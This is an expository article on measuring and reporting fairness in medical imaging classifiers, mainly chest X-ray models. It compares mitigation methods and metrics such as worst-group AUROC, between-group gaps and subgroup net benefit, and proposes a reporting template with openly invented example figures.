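SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use information about patient groups. EnD is designed to separate information about the patient's group from information about the disease. A developer comparing the two on worst-group performance would choose SWAD and reject EnD, but one comparing them on the best-worst gap would prefer EnD.

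No method was significantly better than ordinary training on either metric. For the best-worst gap, the best and worst average ranks are only 2.3 apart, so that ranking could be mostly chance. The worst-group ranking is more informative, since SWAD was significantly better than several other methods.

The two metrics conflict in the results for race on MIMIC-CXR. SAM, which looks for network weights that still work well when changed slightly, had the smallest gap of all eleven methods but also the lowest worst-group AUROC. SWAD had the highest worst-group AUROC but tied for the largest gap.

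| MIMIC-CXR, White and non-White patients | Worse-served group's AUROC | Better-served group's AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.009 |
| SAM | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.001 |

Choosing SAM for its small gap would cost both groups about 4 points of AUROC.

### Choosing which network to keep

Zong and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the rule for choosing the final network. Using only ordinary training, they compared three rules. The first keeps the network with the best overall performance. The second keeps the Pareto-optimal network with the highest worst-group AUROC. The third takes the best AUROC that any network achieved for each group and keeps the network closest to that combination.

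The worst-group rule did significantly better on worst-group AUROC than the overall rule, with an average rank of 1.49 against 2.53. It raised worst-group AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations and did not significantly lower overall AUROC. A developer can therefore help the worst-served group without changing the training method.

On the large data sets MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, worst-group AUROC rose by only 0.001 to 0.006. The large changes came from small data sets and went in both directions, with a gain of 0.080 for age groups on 305 lung scans and a loss of 0.068 for age groups on 384 eye scans. Another data set had 420 eye photographs, of which only about 15 were diseased images from patients under 60. A tenth of the data set was used for validation, so the rule used only one or two diseased images from that group.

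### What nine alternatives did to each group

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. It trained five models per setting, each on a different four-fifths of the development data. It then kept the setting with the highest worst-group AUROC on the remaining fifth, averaged over the five models. The 95% intervals come from resampling both the test images and the five models. The main results are for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR.

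| Method | Gap | Worst group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | Large age gap in AUROC remained | AUROC sometimes higher than with ordinary training | No other method was significantly better |
| Group DRO | Large age gap in AUROC remained | No significant gain over balancing | No significant gain over balancing |
| JTT and ARL, which give more weight to images the network gets wrong | Large age gap in AUROC remained | Worse than with balancing | Calibration worse than with balancing |
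| Penalties on score differences, low weight | Gaps in recall and FPR remained | No gain over balancing | No gain over balancing |
| Penalties on score differences, high weight | Gaps in recall and specificity closed | AUROC and calibration worse | AUROC and calibration worse |

The last two rows describe the same methods. The team selected networks by worst-group AUROC, so they kept those with a low penalty, and the gaps remained. A developer who selected by the gap would have kept the networks with a high penalty and could have reported that the method works, although it would have narrowed the gap by levelling down.

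### Two newer methods and their uncertainty

Moroianu and colleagues built RoentGen-v2, a program that generates artificial chest X-rays from a description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. They trained a classifier first on 565,154 of these images and then on real images from MIMIC-CXR, and compared it with one trained only on the real images. They grouped patients by sex and race or by sex and age, and reported the gaps between groups in AUROC (averaged over eight labels) and in the underdiagnosis rate.

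| Test set and groups | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, synthetic first | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519* |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085* | 0.434 | 0.346* |
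| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490* |

An asterisk marks a reduction larger than the uncertainty implied by the two published 95% intervals, treating the intervals as independent. The underdiagnosis gap shrank in all six comparisons, and three of those reductions pass this test, but only one reduction in the AUROC gap does. Both classifiers were tested on the same patients, so a paired test would probably be more sensitive. However, the intervals come from resampling test images, and Moroianu and colleagues reported no repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be due to the random seed used in training.

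With synthetic pretraining, the AUROC gap on PadChest widened while the underdiagnosis gap shrank. AUROC rose in all eight groups, so worst-group AUROC must have risen too. Synthetic pretraining therefore looks worse on the AUROC gap and better on the other two metrics, for the same networks and patients.

The choice of metric also affects which use of synthetic images looks best. For groups defined by sex and age, classifiers trained on synthetic images alone had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps. But they had lower overall AUROC than the pretrained classifier on every test set.

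The headline averages also depend on which comparisons they include. Moroianu and colleagues report an average reduction of 16.0% in the AUROC gap across only the four comparisons outside MIMIC-CXR. Including the two on MIMIC-CXR lowers the average reduction to 11.6%.

The equalized-odds method that Kurian and colleagues proposed has more evidence from repeated training. They compared it with ordinary training and five other methods on MIMIC-CXR and on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma, with six seeds each. Besides the EOdds score, Kurian and colleagues reported

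EOM = ½ (lowest recall / highest recall + lowest specificity / highest specificity),

where 1 is the best value. Both scores use the same recalls and differ only in using FPR or specificity. That was enough to change the ranking on the eye scans. FaMI, a method that discourages the network from storing information about the patient's group, came second of seven on EOdds but tied with ordinary training for last place on EOM. Group DRO came fifth on EOdds and second on EOM.

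The new method clearly improved on ordinary training. On MIMIC-CXR, EOdds for age fell by 0.18, while the standard errors of the two scores were 0.042 and 0.019. The improvements for race and sex also exceeded their uncertainty, as did the improvements on the eye scans. But the method was not clearly better than its best competitor for any attribute on either data set.

The table by Kurian and colleagues also has a "joint" score, the average over age, race and sex, with its own "±". For the new method on the eye scans, it is 0.226 ± 0.033. The 0.033 equals the standard error of the three attribute scores (0.269, 0.249 and 0.161), so it shows how much the scores differ between attributes, not how much the result would change with different random seeds.

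| Study | Base metric | Summary metric | Training runs | Does the gain exceed the stated uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | AUROC | Minimum and gap | 3 seeds | No method beat ordinary training |
| *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* | AUROC, recall, specificity, calibration | Worst group | 5 models on different parts of the data | No method beat balancing |
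| Moroianu and colleagues | AUROC | Gap | No repeats reported | In 1 of 6 comparisons |
| Moroianu and colleagues | Underdiagnosis rate | Gap | No repeats reported | In 3 of 6 comparisons |
| Kurian and colleagues | Recall and FPR | Ratio of lowest to highest | 6 seeds | Yes against ordinary training, no against the best competitor |

Group DRO was designed to raise worst-group performance, but across these studies it looks better at narrowing gaps. It ranked first on the gap in MEDFAIR, and it lowered EOdds for race on MIMIC-CXR from 0.316 to 0.226. But it did not significantly improve worst-group performance in either of the two large comparisons, and in the study by Pham and colleagues it helped with rare findings on one data set but not on the other.

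### When one set of results supports both verdicts

A method can harm every group by about the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example. It compares six strategies on the NIH images, including networks that try to remove signs of age and sex from the X-rays. The standard deviation of AUROC between groups did not differ significantly among the six strategies (p = 0.32). Worst-group AUROC did (p ≈ 10⁻²⁷), and one of the image-altering networks had the lowest. The second p value is too small because it treats 15 findings from the same patients as independent, but the ranking was very consistent across findings.

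A method can also widen the gap while helping every group, if it helps some more than others. In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) compared networks pretrained on medical images with networks pretrained on everyday photographs. They concluded that medical pretraining gives better overall performance but is less fair, because the gaps were larger. When they combined several networks of each kind, medical pretraining had an AUROC of 0.816 and a gap of 0.014 between the sexes, against 0.804 and 0.008 for everyday photographs. If overall AUROC lies about midway between the two sexes, the worse-served sex had about 0.809 with medical pretraining and 0.800 with everyday photographs. By worst-group performance, the networks judged less fair were the better choice. Balancing the real images used in the final training stage reduced the differences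 between groups but did not remove them.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found another conflict between metrics. With ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR, the FNR for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO and DANN, which trains the classifier against a second network that predicts the patient's group, could close this gap at a similar AUROC. For "no finding", however, networks with smaller error-rate gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups and lower F1 scores, which a developer who checks only AUROC would miss.

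### Do the gains survive in a new hospital?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap stays small at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with six methods and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections. They measured gaps in the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" and in the false negative rate for three diseases.

Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but gaps were much less predictable. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. But the correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more combinations, it was only weakly positive.

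The reason is simple arithmetic. For groups A and B,

new difference = old difference + (change in A − change in B).

A small gap between groups in the training hospital's data may not stay small elsewhere, because the change of setting can affect one group more. One network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

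A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing data from the hospital where it will be used. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice using only data from the training hospital. Choosing the network whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

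The evidence for this advice is weaker than p values as small as about 10⁻¹¹⁷ would normally indicate. The comparison covered 42 combinations of data set, label and attribute, and a rank test on 42 results per method can't produce a p value that small. The test probably used the 1,000 bootstrap averages instead, in which case more resamples would make the p value even smaller.

In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues moved models between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and between two sets of brain scans. Group DRO dropped from first to tenth on the best-worst gap and came last on worst-group AUROC. SWAD stayed first on worst-group AUROC, and ordinary training came second. With only eight combinations, neither Group DRO nor SWAD differed significantly from ordinary training.

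A stable AUROC does not rule out a gap in missed cases. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, researchers moved models that predict patient deaths between regions of the United States. The median change in AUROC was −0.001, but the median difference in FNR between minority and majority patients was 4 percentage points. Some of that difference is chance, because gaps in either direction count as positive.

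Jones and Glocker argue that no method can be best everywhere, because each relies on assumptions about what caused the bias. A hospital should therefore repeat the group comparison on its own patients before using a model.

### A procedure for comparing methods

Trying many methods produces apparent winners by chance. Suppose ten new methods are exactly as good as ordinary training, and each measured gain in worst-group recall has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to gain about 0.03 on average. Real comparisons share patients and a baseline, so the figure will differ, but the winner's measured gain will still tend to overstate its true gain. Judging the methods on several metrics adds chances for a false finding.

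The following procedure limits this problem:

1. Before training, choose one primary metric, such as the lowest recall among named groups at a fixed overall FPR. Also set the largest loss that any group may suffer.
2. Include ordinary training and group balancing, and try the same number of settings for every method.
3. Use the primary metric on validation patients to choose the settings and the checkpoint (the saved version of the network), and set the threshold on the same patients. If a group has only a few ill validation patients, combine results from several validation splits.
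4. Train the chosen version of each method with the same seeds and test all of them on the same untouched patients, so that the differences can be paired.
5. Show the change in every group with its interval, and then the summary metric. Label results on all other metrics as exploratory.

The fixed FPR in step 1 prevents a method from ranking first just because it flags more patients. Step 3 matters even with a good training method. Moroianu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest average AUROC, so they can't have picked it for its small underdiagnosis gap. But another checkpoint might have missed fewer patients in the worst-served group.

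Step 5 lets readers apply a different standard from the developer's. If a new method turned model 1 from the running example into model 3, the table would show both the gain in every group and the wider gap.

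## Reporting the result so that a reader can check it

To judge a fairness claim by their own standard, readers need the results for every group and an explanation of how the evaluator got them. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI, lists details that studies of diagnostic AI often omit, including the choice of threshold, the handling of missing data, subgroup results and uncertainty.

### Many metrics, little clinical testing

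*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature from 2014 to 2024. Of 820 records screened, 41 studies were included, with 62 fairness metrics, only 18 of them meant specifically for health care. The journal version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), reports 42 studies and 63 metrics, 19 of them for health care.

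Most of the metrics come without a confidence interval, and few have had much testing on clinical data. More than half (33 of the 62) depend on a threshold. Only one measures clinical usefulness, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. Matos and colleagues also judged each metric:

| Metric | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in AUROC | Recommended together with a calibration measure | AUROC measures only ranking |
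| Worst-group recall, largest recall difference | Use with caution, as a description | One small group with a poor result can decide the number |
| Ratio of recalls | Inadvisable | Hard to interpret |
| Equalized odds as a single score | Inadvisable | Mixes two kinds of error |
| Differences in accuracy or F1 score | Inadvisable | A flawed model can score better than a correct one |
| Cross-group AUROC | Inadvisable for now | Too little clinical testing |

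Matos and colleagues prefer metrics without a threshold because developers often choose thresholds arbitrarily. But AUROC alone would not have shown the race differences in false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues found, so there is good reason to report calibration with it. If a hospital will use a particular threshold, its patients also need to know the error rates at that threshold. Matos and colleagues accept these error rates when the threshold has a clinical basis and the paper reports both recall and specificity.

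### What the guidelines ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Under the checklist, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and the number of patients and cases in each analysis. They should also explain how they handled missing data and whether they established the diagnosis in the same way for all sociodemographic groups.

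The checklist leaves some things out. Only studies that develop a model have to explain their threshold, although a hospital testing an existing model may well change it. Authors have to report differences between hospitals only if they examined them. No item covers the worst group, the gap expected by chance or the number of training runs. Collins and colleagues describe their items as a minimum, so authors can add all of this.

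*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a newer guideline that covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, including most tests of chest X-ray classifiers. It emphasizes fairness, the origin of the data, the labelling procedure and testing on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to include confidence intervals in applications for AI medical devices.

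### A template, filled in for model 1

The template below adds what the checklist leaves out. The recalls, the numbers of ill patients, the gap and the chance gap come from the running example. Everything marked with an asterisk is invented.

| Line | Model 1 | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and worst harm | Moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the reading list; a missed case waits for hours* | The worst harm determines the primary metric, here recall |
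| Groups and missing attributes | A, B and C, as recorded at admission*; 600 more patients had no recorded group, and the model found 50 of their 60 cases* | Merging or dropping groups changes the minimum and the gap |
| Source of the labels | Two radiologists looked at every image* | Labels taken from reports can repeat doctors' mistakes |
| Threshold | A predicted risk of 10% for everyone, set before testing because clinicians considered a missed case as bad as nine false alarms* | Recall and FPR both depend on it |
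| Worst group | C, with a recall of 0.76 | The minimum alone doesn't show which patients are at risk |
| Best-worst gap | 0.14 in recall; chance gap 0.05 | Equal groups also produce a gap in a finite test set |
| Training runs | Five seeds*; recall in C was 0.77 ± 0.03 (SD between runs, same test patients)*; all other results describe the network to be installed* | "±" has several meanings, and one run may be unusual |
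| Recall by hospital, for A, B and C | North: 0.91, 0.87, 0.80*; South: 0.89, 0.80, 0.70* | Pooled results can hide a hospital where the model does worse |

The group results need their own table, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Group | Ill | Healthy* | Recall | FPR* | AUROC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.10 (0.09–0.11) | 0.97 (0.96–0.97) |
| B | 200 | 1,800 | 0.84 (0.78–0.88) | 0.07 (0.06–0.08) | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) |
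| C | 50 | 450 | 0.76 (0.63–0.86) | 0.04 (0.03–0.06) | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |

Group C has the lowest recall but also the fewest false alarms, and its AUROC is about the same as the others. This suggests that the model ranks C's patients about as well as the others but gives them lower scores. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold that gave C the same FPR as A would raise C's recall from 0.76 to about 0.88. The model would find 6 more cases in C and raise 27 more false alarms. A developer who saw only the recalls might have retrained the network unnecessarily.

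In group C, the model found 14 of 20 cases at South and 24 of 30 at North. With so few cases, the difference between the hospitals could easily be chance.

Matos and colleagues prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to equality regardless of the consequences. If the hospital had required a recall of at least 0.70, groups A and B would clearly pass. C's measured recall is above 0.70, but its interval starts at 0.63, so the hospital would need more patients from C to be sure that C passes.

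Counts also let readers catch errors that they could not find from percentages alone. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, a test of melanoma classifiers, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) list 46 skin lesions from patients with the lightest skin type, 16 of them melanomas. That leaves 30 benign lesions, but the same row of the table gives one classifier 35 false positives. The sensitivities and specificities in that row fit 9 melanomas and 37 benign lesions, so the 16 is probably a mistake.

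### Questioning a one-line claim

Suppose you read in an abstract that a new training method made model 1 fairer because "the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.04". At least two very different results fit this sentence, those of model 2 from the running example and those of an invented model 5.

| | Recall in A | Recall in B | Recall in C | Gap | Cases found, of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1,106 |
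| Model 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 969 |
| Model 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 1,115 |

Compared with model 1, model 2 misses 137 more patients and model 5 misses 9 fewer. A reader should therefore look for every group's recall and false positive rate before and after the change.

The reader also needs to know how much of the change could be chance. Model 2's gap is below its chance gap, so it would probably widen in a new test. Model 5 found five more cases in group C than model 1 did. Even if those were the only cases in C on which the two models disagreed, the evidence that model 5 is better there would be modest. If the models were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same model one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way.

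Both measurements have to use the same groups, since merging or dropping groups can narrow a gap without retraining the model. A careful reader would also check how many methods and metrics the developers tried, whether they used the test patients to choose the best method, and whether the result held with other random seeds and in another hospital.

Abstracts rarely include the answers to these questions, and the guidelines don't require them. The TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts lists performance with confidence intervals but doesn't mention subgroups. It would help to add one sentence, such as "Recall fell from 0.90 to 0.78 in A, from 0.84 to 0.76 in B and from 0.76 to 0.74 in C." Readers would then see that model 2 has lower recall in every group and would not consider it an improvement.

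### Calibration by group

A calibration plot compares the predicted risk with the share of patients who are actually ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting one alongside the AUROC. When researchers test a model on outside data, it strongly recommends including the plot and showing its uncertainty. A fairness report should have one plot per group.

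In the filled-in template, these plots would explain group C's low recall. At the threshold, the odds of disease equal the prevalence odds (1 to 9 in every group) times the score density among ill patients divided by that among healthy patients. If scores are normally distributed, this density ratio is 1 in group A and about 3.6 in group C. So among patients whose predicted risk is 10%, about 10% are ill in A but 29% in C. The model underestimates the risk in C, which justifies lowering the threshold or correcting the scores for that group.

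Dominique and colleagues show that a calibration test can reveal a problem that AUROC misses. They tested the winning classifier from a 2020 melanoma competition on 10,982 images. Its AUROC was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients, and it didn't differ significantly between women and men in either age band. They then trained other models to predict where the classifier's risk estimates were wrong, and checked those predictions on images held out from training. The classifier failed this calibration test and tended to overestimate risk. Age was the patient characteristic most strongly linked to the errors.

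The competition ranked entries by AUROC, which doesn't reward realistic risk estimates, so poor calibration is not very surprising. The test also allowed no tolerance for error, so with almost 11,000 images even a tiny error could be statistically significant. A calibration plot for each age band would show how far off the predicted risk was, which the test result doesn't show.

### Net benefit by group

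Recall and FPR leave the reader to decide how many false alarms a detected case is worth. Net benefit puts this judgement into the formula. For *N* patients and a risk threshold *t*, it is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / *N*.

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one detected case. In group C, model 1 finds 38 cases and raises 18 false alarms among 500 patients, so its net benefit is (38 − 2)/500, or 0.072, equivalent to finding 72 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0.080 in group A and 0.077 in group B. The lower threshold for C would raise its net benefit to 0.078, so the 6 extra cases are worth the 27 extra false alarms. This holds unless clinicians consider a missed case less than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

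These values are comparable only because the invented prevalence is the same in all three groups. Even a perfect model can't have a net benefit above the prevalence, so a group with less disease will usually get a lower value. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore proposed

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *p* + *λ* × net benefit,

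where *p* is the group's prevalence and *λ* is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A group without any disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone is ill and untreated scores 0. This is the only clinical usefulness metric that Matos and colleagues found. They recommend it when the benefit lies mainly in patients staying healthy, but want more testing.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried it on a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention programme, using data from 477,558 people in the UK. Values are per 10,000 people:

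| | Asian | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,380 | 9,801 | 421 |
| Model that includes ethnicity | 9,435 | 9,808 | 373 |

The model helped both groups and narrowed the gap. A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and gave them 32 points less benefit. The remaining gap of 373 points mostly reflects how common diabetes is in each group, so the gains of 55 and 7 points are a better measure of the model's effect. The gap can also narrow through levelling down. For example, referring a random 5% of people narrowed it by 25 points but left both groups worse off.

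Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend routinely reporting subgroup net benefit, which is particularly useful when treatment is scarce. In their lung cancer example, only 3% of people could have a scan. Across the best available choices of thresholds, net benefit varied by 4.2 points per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth of the population, but by only 0.8 for the whole population. A health service could therefore prioritize the most deprived with little loss of net benefit overall.
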